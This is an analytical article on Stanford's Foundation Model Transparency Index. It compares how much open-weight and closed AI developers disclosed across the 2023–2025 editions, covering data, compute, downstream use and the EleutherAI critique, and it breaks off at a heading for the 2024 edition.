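# Open and closed AI developers in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

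## How the index scores companies, and the overall gap between open and closed developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they tell the public about their most important models. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched it in October 2023 and released further editions in May 2024 and December 2025. A foundation model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 2, is a large AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses. The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company, such as whether it discloses the size of its training data, and give one point for each yes. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares this design with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which also combines narrow measures to assess something too broad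 to measure directly.

Open AI developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who downloads these can run and modify the model. Closed developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access through an API, an interface through which customers send requests. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) calls whether companies should release weights "one of the most contentious policy debates in AI", and its results seemed relevant to that debate. The three open companies all finished in the top four and scored on average 20 points more than the seven closed ones. In 2024 that lead shrank to less than two points. In 2025 the open companies' average was 15 points higher, but the closed companies had the higher median. Much of the change between years comes from differences in which companies were in each group.

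### Indicators, flagships and scorers

The 100 questions, which the researchers call indicators, fall into three groups. Upstream indicators cover the data, human labour, computing power and methods used to build a model. Model indicators cover the finished product, including its size, abilities and risks. Downstream indicators cover what happens after release, such as usage rules, the handling of user data and effects on society. The 2023 and 2024 editions had 32 upstream, 33 model and 35 downstream indicators; the 2025 edition has 34, 30 and 36. All indicators carry the same weight, so in the first two editions a company gained as much by publishing its terms of service as by publishing what it pays data workers.

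The index gives companies points for disclosing information, whatever that information shows. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which presents the first edition, explains that a company will generally get the feedback point if it openly states that it has no way for users to give feedback. A company whose wording is too vague gets no point. When a disclosure seemed worth half a point, the researchers usually rounded up, according to the first version of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024).

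The researchers score each company on a single flagship model, because most companies have many models and may disclose more about some than others. In 2023 the researchers chose the flagships themselves, based on which model was most prominent or capable. In 2024 the companies chose, with guidance to weigh resources spent, capability and societal impact. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that a company may nominate its most transparent model instead of its most important one, and that outsiders cannot see which model is behind an API. The companies that filed reports in 2025 again chose their own flagships, this time in consultation with the researchers.

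Two researchers independently score every company on every indicator. They agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 decisions in 2023, 85.3% of 1,400 in 2024 and 89.4% of 1,300 in 2025, and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then sees its scores and can contest them. In 2023, eight of the ten companies contested an average of between eight and nine scores each, and they gained only 1.25 points on average. They could cite only information that had been public by 15 September 2023. In the later editions, companies could also publish new information to gain points, and the exchange took weeks of emails and video calls. In 2025 it raised scores by an average of 9.7 points, and by 19 for AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up that sells language models to businesses.

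The authors disclose their outside ties, a few of which involve companies on the list. Shayne Longpre had worked on projects affiliated with BigCode, part of the top-scoring developer of 2024. Kevin Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after that year's scores were final.

### Three ways of gathering the information

For the first edition, the researchers searched the internet for anything the ten companies had published about their flagship models. This method measures what a determined outsider can find, but it can miss published information and doesn't prompt companies to disclose more.

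In 2024 the researchers kept the same 100 indicators and standards but asked companies to submit reports. Of the 19 companies they approached, 14 agreed. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of that year's paper, reports that companies released previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators on average. This added 14.2 points to the average score, a large part of its rise from 37 to 58 between the two editions. The new procedure could change a company's score substantially. AI21 Labs went from 25 to 75 in about half a year with the same model, whose weights stayed closed.

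The 2025 edition mixes the two methods. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and received reports from seven: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer (an American start-up that also sells to businesses). They used public sources to compile reports on six others, which they considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. An AI agent helped with the search. On average, it found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information that the human team had found on eight.

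The questions also changed. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, derived 36 from old ones by splitting, merging or rewriting them, and added 55 new ones. Several standards became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing what its model can do as broadly as "text generation"; companies must now name the specific abilities they optimised for in the last phase of training. As Wan and colleagues acknowledge, the drop in the average from 58 to 41 therefore reflects harder questions, different companies and fewer self-written reports as well as any real decline in transparency. Companies did withdraw some information they had earlier disclosed, but the overall drop doesn't measure how much. No newer edition appears to have come out since December 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a general survey of the AI field, repeats the finding that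 transparency fell in 2025.

### What counts as open

A company can keep a model entirely in-house, give a few testers access, offer it through a website or an API, publish the weights, or publish the weights together with the training data. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes this scale of openness but, for simplicity, classifies a developer as open if the public can download the weights of its flagship model and closed otherwise.

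Release practices varied within both the open and closed groups. Of the three open developers in 2023, Hugging Face and Stability AI had released both the weights and the training data of their models (BLOOMZ, a language model, and Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator), while Meta had released only the weights of Llama 2. The closed group contained six models available through an API and one, Inflection-1, that the researchers classed as fully closed at the time.

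Some classifications in 2024 were borderline. Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, gave some customers the weights of its flagship model to run on their own premises, but the researchers counted the company as closed because the public could not get them. Microsoft counted as open that year because it nominated Phi-2, a model with downloadable weights. Because the label is based on the flagship model, it can mislead about the company as a whole. OpenAI, for example, published the weights of its speech model Whisper but is classified as closed in all three editions.

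The table gives each company's overall score. The means and medians are calculations from these published scores.

| Edition | Group | Companies and scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Open (3) | Meta 54, Hugging Face 53, Stability AI 47 | 51.3 | 53 |
| 2023 | Closed (7) | OpenAI 48, Google 40, Anthropic 36, Cohere 34, AI21 Labs 25, Inflection 21, Amazon 12 | 30.9 | 34 |
| 2024 | Open (6) | BigCode/Hugging Face/ServiceNow 85, Microsoft 62, Meta 60, Stability AI 58, Mistral 55, Adept 33 | 58.8 | 59 |
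| 2024 | Closed (8) | AI21 Labs 75, Aleph Alpha 75, IBM 64, Writer 56, Anthropic 51, OpenAI 49, Google 47, Amazon 41 | 57.3 | 53.5 |
| 2025 | Open (5) | IBM 95, AI21 Labs 66, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 50.0 | 32 |
| 2025 | Closed (8) | Writer 72, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 34.9 | 37 |

### How large the gap is

In 2023 the two groups' scores hardly overlapped, though the open group had only three companies. The open company scored higher in 20 of the 21 possible pairings of an open company with a closed one. The exception was OpenAI, which scored one point higher than Stability AI. The upstream indicators accounted for about 14 points of the 20-point gap between the group averages.

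The same count for 2024 gives 27 pairs out of 48, slightly more than half. Bommasani and colleagues report a lead of 5.5 points that year, based on the difference between the medians. The difference between the means is only 1.6 points.

Closed companies caught up mostly because different companies took part in the second edition, and only in small part because they were asked directly. Among the eight developers in both editions, the open lead fell from 19 points to 15. These eight include Hugging Face, which was scored in 2024 jointly with the software company ServiceNow and their research collaboration BigCode, for the code-writing model StarCoder. Three new closed companies, Aleph Alpha, IBM and Writer, averaged 65, while three new open ones, Microsoft, Mistral and Adept, averaged 50. Cohere and Inflection, which had scored 34 and 21 as closed companies, declined to take part.

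Adept, a start-up whose flagship model, Fuyu-8B, had downloadable weights, came last in 2024 with 33 points. This contradicts the 2025 paper, in which Wan and colleagues write that the lowest scorer was closed in all three editions. The lowest scorer was closed only in 2023 (Amazon) and 2025 (Midjourney and xAI, tied). They also write that the top scorer was open in all three editions, which is correct.

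In 2025, open developers had a mean score 15 points higher than closed developers but a median five points lower. The five open developers scored 95, 66, 32, 31 and 26, for a mean of 50.0 and a median of 32. The eight closed developers scored 72, 46, 41, 39, 35, 18, 14 and 14, for a mean of 34.9 and a median of 37. If each open developer is compared with each closed one, the open developer scores higher in 24 of the 40 pairs. Without IBM's 95, the highest score in the index's history, the open mean drops to 38.8.

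Wan and colleagues compare means, whereas the 2024 paper compared medians, so the open leads of 5.5 points in 2024 and 15 points in 2025 are not directly comparable. In both years, the published measure shows a larger open lead than the other measure would, though there is no sign that this was deliberate.

The 2025 paper notes that the open group has split in two. IBM and AI21 Labs score high, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, arguably the three most prominent open developers of that year, all land in the bottom half. Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), concludes that openness correlates with transparency but "isn't sufficient" for it. The two subgroups average 81 and 30, according to the paper's introduction, which matches the final scores (80.5 and 29.7 before rounding). Section 5.2 instead gives 82.5 and 25.3, which do not match. These are probably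 left over from an earlier round of scoring, since the same section elsewhere lists Anthropic at 43 and Meta at 28, each three points below its final score.

### Companies that changed groups

Meta is the only company that was open in all three editions. It scored 54 in 2023, 60 in 2024 and 31 in 2025. Hugging Face and Stability AI, the other two open developers in 2023, are missing from the 2025 edition. Stability AI did not answer the researchers' invitation, and Microsoft, which was open in 2024, declined. The open group in 2025 instead includes two Chinese companies that the researchers had never scored before and two companies that used to be closed.

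These two, AI21 Labs and IBM, had closed flagships in 2024 and nominated models with downloadable weights in 2025. Mistral, a French start-up, moved from the open Mistral 7B to the closed Mistral Medium 3. If all three had kept their 2024 labels and received the same 2025 scores, the open group would consist of Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, with a mean of 26.8, and the closed group would average 46.9. Open developers would then trail by 20 points instead of leading by 15.

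Companies that switched between open and closed may be more informative than the group averages, because each can be compared with itself. If releasing weights makes a company more transparent, its score should rise when it opens up and fall when it closes. This was true of IBM, which rose from 64 to 95 when it opened up, and Mistral, which fell from 55 to 18 when it closed. But AI21 Labs fell from 75 to 66 when it opened its weights.

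Even the two cases that fit are weak evidence, because too much else changed at the same time. Most of the indicators were new or rewritten. Mistral filed its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to rely on what they could find. IBM filed both times, and in 2025 it modelled almost every answer on the sample disclosures the researchers had sent out. It gained in all three domains, including 13 points downstream, where publishing weights should help least. IBM seems to have decided to do well on the index. Writer's score rose from 56 to 72, although the company never released its flagship model's weights.

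### Business customers and self-written reports

Two other traits predict the 2025 scores better than open weights do, and the first is whom a company sells to. Wan and colleagues classify companies by whether they have a consumer app on the Google Play Store, their own API for the flagship model, or both. They treat the four companies with only an API (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) as focused on business customers, and these average 68 points. The seven with both average about 30, and the two with only an app, Meta and Midjourney, average 22.5.

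The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that business customers ask harder questions because a firm that builds a product on another company's model takes on that model's risks. This is plausible, but selling to businesses could also reduce public disclosure. The 2024 paper observed that companies that do so tend to inform their customers privately, and that several had asked for certain indicators to be marked "not applicable". One company that declined to take part in 2025 said that this kind of transparency does not suit a firm that sells to businesses. Both of the high-scoring open developers belong to the business-focused group. Outside that group, the open lead is only 1.7 points, with the three open companies averaging 29.7 and the six closed ones 28.0. Inside it, the lead is 25 points, but there are only two companies on each side, and Writer, which is closed, outscored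 AI21 Labs, which is open.

The other trait is whether a company wrote its own report. The seven that did so average 54 points, and the six whose reports the researchers compiled average 25. Part of the gap arises because a company can reveal things in its own report that no search would find. But the companies that didn't write one may also be more secretive to begin with. To check this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as a change log or terms of use. Writing its own report should give a company no advantage on these. Companies that wrote their own reports still did better, with 4.6 points out of six against 3.5. This gap is narrower than the one in overall scores, so both explanations are probably partly right.

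Self-reporting explains the open developers' lead less neatly than business model does. Similar shares of the two groups wrote their own reports, three of the five open developers and four of the eight closed ones. Among these companies, the open ones average 64.0 and the closed ones 46.8. Among companies whose reports the researchers prepared, the averages are 29.0 and 23.0. Open developers lead in both comparisons, but IBM again accounts for most of the larger gap. Without it, the self-reporting open companies average 48.5. IBM and AI21 Labs are open, sell to businesses and wrote their own reports, and thirteen companies are too few to tell which of these traits matters. Writer is the closest to a test case because it also sells to businesses and wrote its own report, but does not release its weights. It scored 72.

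## What developers disclose about data, labour, computing power and the model itself

Most of open developers' lead in 2023 came from the upstream indicators, which cover how a model is built. Open developers earned an average of 53% of these points (median 50%), and closed developers earned 9% (median 9%). Of the 32 available points, Hugging Face earned 21, Stability AI 16 and Meta 14. The highest-scoring closed developer, OpenAI, earned 7, followed by Google with 6, Anthropic with 5 and Cohere with 3. AI21 Labs, Inflection and Amazon earned none.

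*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* also compares the median open and closed developers on each indicator, counting a point when more than half of a group earned it. The median open developer was ahead on 18 upstream indicators and the median closed developer on none. At most three of the seven closed developers met any given upstream indicator.

### How much of the 2023 gap is upstream

The table splits the overall gap by domain. The averages are calculations from the published scores, and small differences are due to rounding.

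| Domain (indicators) | Open (3) | All closed (7) | Gap | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream (32) | 17.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| Model (33) | 17.0 | 12.9 | 4.1 | 16.7 | 0.3 |
| Downstream (35) | 17.3 | 15.0 | 2.3 | 18.7 | −1.3 |
| Total | 51.3 | 30.9 | 20.5 | 41.3 | 10.0 |

About two-thirds of the open developers' 20.5-point lead is upstream. Much of the rest comes from the four lowest-scoring closed companies, which pulled down the closed average in every domain. Against OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alone, the open developers' overall lead halves to 10 points, but their upstream lead hardly shrinks, at 11 points. The two groups are practically level on the model indicators, and the closed companies are slightly ahead downstream. This comparison favours the closed side because it includes only its three highest scorers.

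The widest percentage gap between open and closed developers was in Data Access, which covers whether outsiders can search or obtain the training data. Open developers averaged 67% and closed developers 0%. The averages were 67% and 7% for Data Mitigations (steps to protect privacy and copyright) and 92% and 29% for Methods (training stages, objectives and software). Data Access and Data Mitigations have only two indicators each, so together they account for about 2.5 points of the 14-point upstream gap. The larger Data subdomain, which includes the size and sources of the training data, accounts for 3.8 points, labour and computing power for about 2.6 each, and Methods for 2.5.

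Open developers' lead on labour comes largely from Hugging Face, which earned six of the seven points for a model built with data from volunteers. Meta earned two and Stability AI one. Anthropic, a closed developer that disclosed wages and the instructions it gave to workers, also earned two. Meta and Stability AI scored highest on computing power, with four of seven points each. Both disclosed their carbon emissions, and Meta also disclosed its energy use. Hugging Face earned only one point for computing power.

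### What the weights reveal by themselves

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can count its parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and examine its architecture. Four of the 2023 indicators cover this kind of information: the model's components, its size, its architecture, and whether outsiders have full access to it. Open developers averaged 3.7 of these four points and closed developers 0.3, so about 3.4 points of the overall gap follow more or less directly from releasing the weights.

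All four are model indicators in the Model Basics and Model Access subdomains, where open developers led by 4.5 points. That lead is larger than their lead in the whole model domain, so closed developers were slightly ahead on the remaining model indicators. Even in these two subdomains, points depend more on documentation than on availability. For example, Stability AI missed the point for model size, although anyone with the weights of Stable Diffusion 2 could have counted its parameters.

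Releasing weights doesn't explain the open developers' lead on upstream indicators, because weights don't show which websites the training data came from, what the annotators earned or how much electricity the training took. A company has to decide separately to publish that information. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 but earned no points for data access and did not disclose its data sources. Hugging Face and Stability AI did well on data access because they had also released their training data.

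*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that people may underrate how much releasing weights, data and code contributes to broader transparency. A simpler explanation is that the same attitude leads developers both to release these assets and to disclose other information. BLOOMZ, for example, came out of BigScience, an open research collaboration, and people who work this way tend to document their data as well as share their models. The 2023 scores include only three open companies, too few to separate the two explanations. In their 2024 paper, Bommasani and colleagues describe the difference between open and closed developers as a reflection of the current state of the industry, not something inherent in releasing weights.

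### Why companies keep data and computing power secret

Six upstream indicators defeated every company in 2023, including the open ones. Nobody adequately disclosed who had created the training data, under which licences it came, how much of it was under copyright or whether it contained personal information. Nobody gave the amount of computing power precisely enough, or described the environmental impact beyond energy and carbon. (The paper's text lists copyright mitigations in place of personal information, but its table of scores gives Hugging Face that point.)

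Part of the problem was technical, because methods for tracing who created text and images collected from across the web were immature. The researchers also give two reasons why companies may not want to disclose what they know.

The first reason developers withhold details about their data is legal risk. Details about copyright and licences were at issue in lawsuits against AI companies, and a company that lists its sources may give plaintiffs evidence. Such lawsuits can be expensive. Wan and colleagues cite the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay to settle one copyright case. The 2024 paper adds that training data may contain private or illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse, for which a company could be liable. Aleph Alpha gave a more unusual legal reason for not sharing its data, saying that German copyright law required it to delete the data after training.

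Competition is the other reason. Companies may regard their choice of data as an advantage over rivals, and Wan and colleagues suggest that heavy investment in chips and data centres has led them to see computing power the same way. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI openly declined to describe the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. Disclosing computing power could also bring legal trouble, because it makes a model's environmental footprint easier to work out.

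Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of the competition argument. In 2023, 82 of the 100 indicators were each met by at least one company, and they infer that matching these disclosures is unlikely to seriously damage a business. That inference seems hasty for the upstream domain. Of the 26 upstream indicators that anyone met, five were met only by Hugging Face, including those on data sources and on where data workers live. A research collaboration's willingness to publish such facts is weak evidence of how much doing so would harm a company that depends on selling access to its model.

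Legal risk does not fully explain disclosure either. Stability AI knew of the dispute over copyright, having argued that American fair-use law protects training on copyrighted works, yet the training data of its 2023 flagship was public. But the trend since then fits the legal explanation. Data Access was the only subdomain whose average score fell, from 20% in 2023 to 7% in 2024. The 7% represents two points, both earned by the BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow collaboration, which received every upstream point. Stability AI, scored that year on a new video model, had lost both of its data access points.

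### A smaller lead in 2024

The median open developer scored only three points more than the median closed developer on upstream indicators in 2024, down from a lead of 13 the year before. Open developers' lead still came from these indicators, since the medians were equal downstream. But upstream scores in the open group now ranged from 32 for the BigCode collaboration to one for Adept, so open weights were a poor guide to what a particular company would disclose.

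Closed companies raised their scores partly by publishing figures on computing power. The average score for computing power across all 14 companies rose from 17% to 51%. Six companies disclosed for the first time how much computation they had used, and four disclosed for the first time how much energy they had used. Writer, for example, reported using 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, consuming 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitting the equivalent of 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI21 Labs published similar figures.

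Open developers kept their widest leads on data labour, data and model access. The labour lead is hard to interpret because a developer can earn these points by stating that it uses no data workers from outside its own organisation, and the three that did so (the BigCode collaboration, Microsoft and Mistral) were all open. Disclosing this is useful, but it is different from disclosing how a developer treats such workers. Among the developers that disclosed using outside data workers, only Stability AI said what it paid them. Without the three developers that reported using none, the average labour score drops from 50% to 36%.

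### The 2025 results

The new questions in 2025 make scores hard to compare across years, but open and closed developers can still be compared with each other. The table gives averages calculated from the published subdomain scores. Data Acquisition covers how a company obtained its data, and Data Properties covers features such as size and languages. Model Information, which is part of the model domain, covers a model's size, its architecture, any models it derives from, and the time and computation it needs to produce an answer.

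| Subdomain (indicators) | Open mean | Closed mean | Open median | Closed median | Open mean without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Acquisition (12) | 52% | 18% | 33% | 13% | 40% |
| Data Properties (5) | 32% | 5% | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| Compute (9) | 40% | 17% | 22% | 6% | 25% |
| Model Information (4) | 80% | 13% | 75% | 0% | 75% |

Open developers lead on every line, by mean and by median, though the closed group had the higher median overall that year. The first three subdomains contain 26 of the 34 upstream indicators. On these 26, open developers averaged 11.4 points with a median of 7, and closed developers averaged 3.9 with a median of 2. When each open developer is compared with each closed one, the open developer scores higher on these indicators in 35 of the 40 pairs, and higher overall in 24.

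The gap between open and closed developers is clearest in Model Information, the only one of the four subdomains where removing IBM makes little difference. All five open developers disclosed their model's basic properties, its architecture and its dependence on other models. No closed developer described its architecture in enough detail to earn the point, and Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the whole subdomain. Publishing weights exposes most of this information, so an open developer reveals little more by documenting it. A separate indicator in the 2025 edition gives a company one point for releasing its weights.

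The best-known open developers did much worse on the indicators that require a further decision. DeepSeek and Meta each earned seven of the 26 points for data and computing power, and Alibaba earned four. Google earned five, and Amazon and Anthropic earned three each. The three open companies scored a few points higher than most closed ones, and each earned one of those extra points by stating the size of its training data. DeepSeek also disclosed the length of its final training run and the hardware it used. Meta published an emissions estimate of 1,999 tonnes, roughly the emissions from a year's electricity use in 268 American homes.

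IBM earned all 34 upstream points for detailed answers, which Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* publishes with the researchers' scores. IBM named its five largest public datasets and the four companies and organisations that licensed data to it. It estimated that 80% of its documents, excluding computer code, were in English. It reported that one final training run used 5.66 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and that the whole model family, including experiments, used about nine times as many. It also told the researchers that the model had cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data.

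A developer can get a perfect score without disclosing everything. IBM does not give the public its training data, but it earned the point for external access by naming an outside auditor that could see the data. It earned another for saying that a contract forbade it to disclose what it paid one data supplier, and five more for stating that it had used no customer data and no newly commissioned human data. IBM's figure for the final training run is for Granite 3.0, although the researchers scored the company on Granite 3.3. They were stricter in 2023, when Hugging Face got no credit for a study of environmental impact because the study covered the model from which BLOOMZ was derived.

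Writer disclosed most of this information without releasing its model's weights. Only Writer and IBM earned all nine points for computing power, and only they disclosed what their models cost. Writer's cost around $7–8 million. On the 26 indicators for data and computing power, Writer earned 18 points, more than any open developer except IBM. In 2024, when its flagship model was closed, AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and emissions. In 2025 it released its weights but disclosed none of the three. This supports the warning from Stanford University (2025) that an open release does not guarantee transparency about training computation.

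Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists ten companies that disclosed nothing about energy, carbon or water. The ten are three of the five open developers and seven of the eight closed ones. The exceptions were IBM, Meta and Writer.

Wan and colleagues conclude that lawsuits and competition can explain why upstream scores are low but not why they range from 0 to 34, and that much depends on what each company chooses to do. IBM's pitch to customers fits this conclusion. Heiko Ludwig, who manages the data platforms for the company's models, describes it in IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* as "Here is how the sausage is made". But companies don't all face the same choice. Wan and colleagues observe that the developers thought to use the most computing power are the most secretive about it. IBM and Writer, which reported model costs of about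 $10 million or less, probably had less to lose by publishing their figures than a company spending far more to stay ahead of its rivals.

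## What developers disclose about risks, use and impact

Closed developers should find it easier than open developers to disclose how people use their models. A company that sells access through an API processes every request its customers send, so it can see how they use the model. When a company publishes weights, other people run the model on their own machines, and the company usually can't see what they do with it.

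Four of the researchers behind the index had found a similar trade-off in June 2023. *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 12 requirements from the European Parliament's draft of the EU's AI law, with up to four points for each. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, earned 19 of 20 points for data and computing power. Google's closed model PaLM 2 earned 11 of 12 for deployment. The researchers explained that publishing weights makes it harder to monitor or influence how people use a model. Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) summarised the result as open models scoring higher on transparency and closed ones on risk mitigation.

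Neither open nor closed developers were uniformly ahead. According to Tech Brew (2023), the open model BLOOM had the top score, 36 of 48, but Meta's LLaMA, also open, got only 21, behind the closed models PaLM 2 with 27 and GPT-4 with 25. PaLM 2's high deployment score is weak evidence of disclosure about use, because the deployment requirements covered matters such as where a company offers its model and what documentation it gives to firms building on it. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that the EU add a requirement to disclose usage patterns, such as how often people use a model for medical advice or legal documents.

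### A small downstream lead in 2023

The first edition of the index covered use in its downstream indicators, where open developers earned an average of 49% of the points and closed developers 43%. But the two highest scorers were closed developers, OpenAI with 60% and Google with 54%. Meta and Stability AI followed with 51% each, and Hugging Face and Anthropic tied at 46%.

Open developers' lead depends heavily on Amazon, a closed developer that scored 17%. Without Amazon, the closed average rises to 47% and the lead shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.8, out of 35. There is some reason to exclude it, since its model was at an early stage of release and had no public user interface by the cut-off date, which automatically lost it two points. The closed developers' median was higher than the open developers' on four downstream indicators and lower on three.

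Most of the lead also comes from questions that have little to do with use. Calculated from the published scores, open developers' lead was 1.6 points on Model Updates (version numbers, change logs and plans for retiring a model) and 1.3 on Distribution, and they trailed elsewhere. Some of these points follow almost directly from publishing weights. The researchers gave credit for a retirement policy if users ran no risk of losing the model, as when they can download it. All three open developers earned that point and another for disclosing a licence, while only two of the seven closed developers earned each. These two indicators account for 1.4 points of the 2.3-point lead.

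Bommasani and colleagues write that their findings "dispel the belief" that greater control over deployment makes closed developers more transparent about it. The research team's launch post, AI as Normal Technology's *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* (2023), argues that closed developers should in theory score much higher on downstream use, but reports "no substantive difference". This more careful wording fits the numbers better, because closed developers disclosed hardly more about how people used their models, even though they had a better view of it.

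### Impact

The Impact subdomain covers use most directly, and it had the lowest average score in the 2023 index, at 11%. No company earned a point for disclosing which market sectors its model affected, how many people it affected, how usage broke down by country, or what users could do if it harmed them, and none published a usage report. Eight companies each earned one of the seven points, and Anthropic and Amazon earned none.

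Open and closed developers earned their single points on Impact for different disclosures. Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI got theirs for disclosing how many applications depended on their models. The researchers gave them credit because Hugging Face's website, where developers share models, lists the small applications hosted there that use each one. They call this scoring generous and the list "a poor proxy" for the real number. OpenAI, Google, Cohere, AI21 Labs and Inflection got their point for describing how they monitor use. Open developers averaged 14% on Impact and closed developers 10%, a difference that depends entirely on Hugging Face's list.

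Open developers could have scored higher without knowing anything about their users, because a company could earn the monitoring point by saying that it did not monitor a channel, and the redress point by saying that it offered no redress. Bommasani and colleagues argue that an open developer can be fully transparent by being clear about what it does and doesn't track. That works for these two indicators, but the other five require an estimate or a summary, such as the number of people affected, which an open developer may be unable to produce. The researchers suggest that the companies distributing a model could pass such information back to its developer.

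A developer can therefore score zero either because it lacks the information or because it hasn't published it. Hugging Face probably didn't know which industries used BLOOMZ, whereas OpenAI ran GPT-4 on its own service and could at least have published usage by country. No company summarised the feedback it had received or the requests governments had made, though this shouldn't require knowing what happens on other people's machines.

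### Where closed developers led

Closed developers had higher averages in seven of the 23 subdomains. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Subdomain (indicators) | Open mean | Closed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (2) | 0.0% | 35.7% |
| Model Behavior Policy (3) | 11.1% | 28.6% |
| Usage Policy (5) | 33.3% | 48.6% |
| Model Mitigations (5) | 20.0% | 28.6% |
| Downstream Documentation (2) | 66.7% | 71.4% |
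| Capabilities (5) | 60.0% | 62.9% |
| Risks (7) | 23.8% | 24.5% |

Trustworthiness covers tests of qualities such as reliability, and Model Mitigations covers changes to the model that reduce its risks. Usage policies govern what users may do, and model behaviour policies govern what the model may produce. Closed developers led by only 2.7 points in total across these subdomains. The two groups scored almost the same on Risks, and the closed developers' lead on Trustworthiness came only from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs.

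Bommasani and colleagues suggest two reasons closed developers disclose more. These developers may have more resources or stronger incentives to work on responsible AI, and many build products on their flagship models, which gives customers a reason to ask about rules of use. Meta's scores support the explanation based on resources. Meta, a large company that releases its weights, earned four of seven points on Risks and three of five on Model Mitigations, the same as OpenAI and more than any other developer. Hugging Face earned none on either, and Stability AI earned one on Risks. Releasing weights therefore doesn't seem to be what kept other open developers from disclosing more about safety.

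The paper gives the number of subdomains where open developers led as 17 in its introduction and 15 in its detailed analysis. Fifteen is almost certainly right, because 15 open leads, seven closed leads and one tie (User Data Protection, where every company had the same score) add up to the index's 23 subdomains. The numbers of indicators in these three groups, 68, 29 and three, also add up to the index's total of 100.

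### The EleutherAI critique

Soon after the first edition came out, four researchers argued that the index was biased against open models. EleutherAI published their critique on its blog in October 2023, and one of them published a version titled *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* in a newsletter (Lambert, 2023). All four had a stake in the matter, because they had worked on the project behind BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions involved in it. Rishi Bommasani and Shayne Longpre, who co-wrote the index, had also contributed to BLOOM, from which BLOOMZ was derived.

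The critics mainly object that the index assesses commercial services, not models. A company that runs a chatbot can ban users, explain its reasons and hear appeals, but a research group that publishes a model under a licence does none of this and still loses points for not describing it. The critics count more than ten questions, several of them about impact, that do not fit BLOOMZ or any other research model with a permissive licence. They write that Hugging Face could not know what fraction of applications belonged to each industry, and that secretly tracking users to find out would betray their trust.

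The critics also object to the weighting. Researchers generally consider a project transparent if it releases its model, data and evaluation methods, but a project that does all this could score as low as 30, by their estimate. Access to weights and training data is worth three points of 100. They rescored BLOOMZ and arrived at 85 instead of 53. (The version in Lambert's newsletter says 87.)

Some of the critics' complaints are about plain errors. The researchers gave BLOOMZ no credit for naming the owner of the computers used to train it, although, according to EleutherAI, the BLOOMZ paper names the owner. The index's list of sources for BLOOMZ includes that paper and several others, so the critics are wrong to infer that the researchers ignored academic papers in general. The omission looks more like an oversight.

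The index's launch post accepted part of the criticism in advance by granting that many indicators are easier for closed developers to satisfy. EleutherAI also quotes the index team as telling critics that a developer earns points by stating that it does not store or sell user data. The critics find it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in writing everything that someone might one day ask about. This objection seems fair for the first edition, when developers did not know the questions in advance, but less convincing for later editions, when they did. Lambert adds that Longpre privately acknowledged flaws in the method and said the team had preferred to do something about transparency despite them, though this is one side's account of a private conversation.

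The authors replied that publishing weights helps a developer earn six points, including those for version numbers and change logs. The critics answered that GPT-4 got five of the six without published weights. This is true, but GPT-4 is the most favourable example they could have picked. All three open developers earned all six points, while the seven closed developers averaged 2.4.

If the critics' score for BLOOMZ is correct, the average for open developers in 2023 would rise from 51.3 to 62.0, and their lead over closed developers would grow from about 20 points to 31. The open median would rise only from 53 to 54, because only one company's score changes. The critics argue that open models' higher scores, despite the bias, show how wide the gap really is.

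A test on the other companies gives the same result, but weaker. The critics say four indicators suit only commercial services: who may use the model, whether users get reasons for enforcement, whether they can appeal, and whether they are told that they are dealing with an AI system. Dropping these four for every developer widens open developers' lead on downstream questions from 2.3 points to 2.9. BLOOMZ did, however, earn the point for telling users that they are dealing with an AI system.

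The alleged bias, if real, somewhat strengthens the finding that open developers disclosed more in 2023, but it is hard to say by how much. The critics rescored only the model they were connected with, and they write that they found similar errors for other models. Correcting those might raise closed developers' scores too. The index also favours open developers in places, such as by giving a point for a retirement policy. The critique weakens the findings on impact more, because an open developer may score low there because it doesn't know its model's impact, and more pressure to disclose would not change that.

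### The 2024 edition

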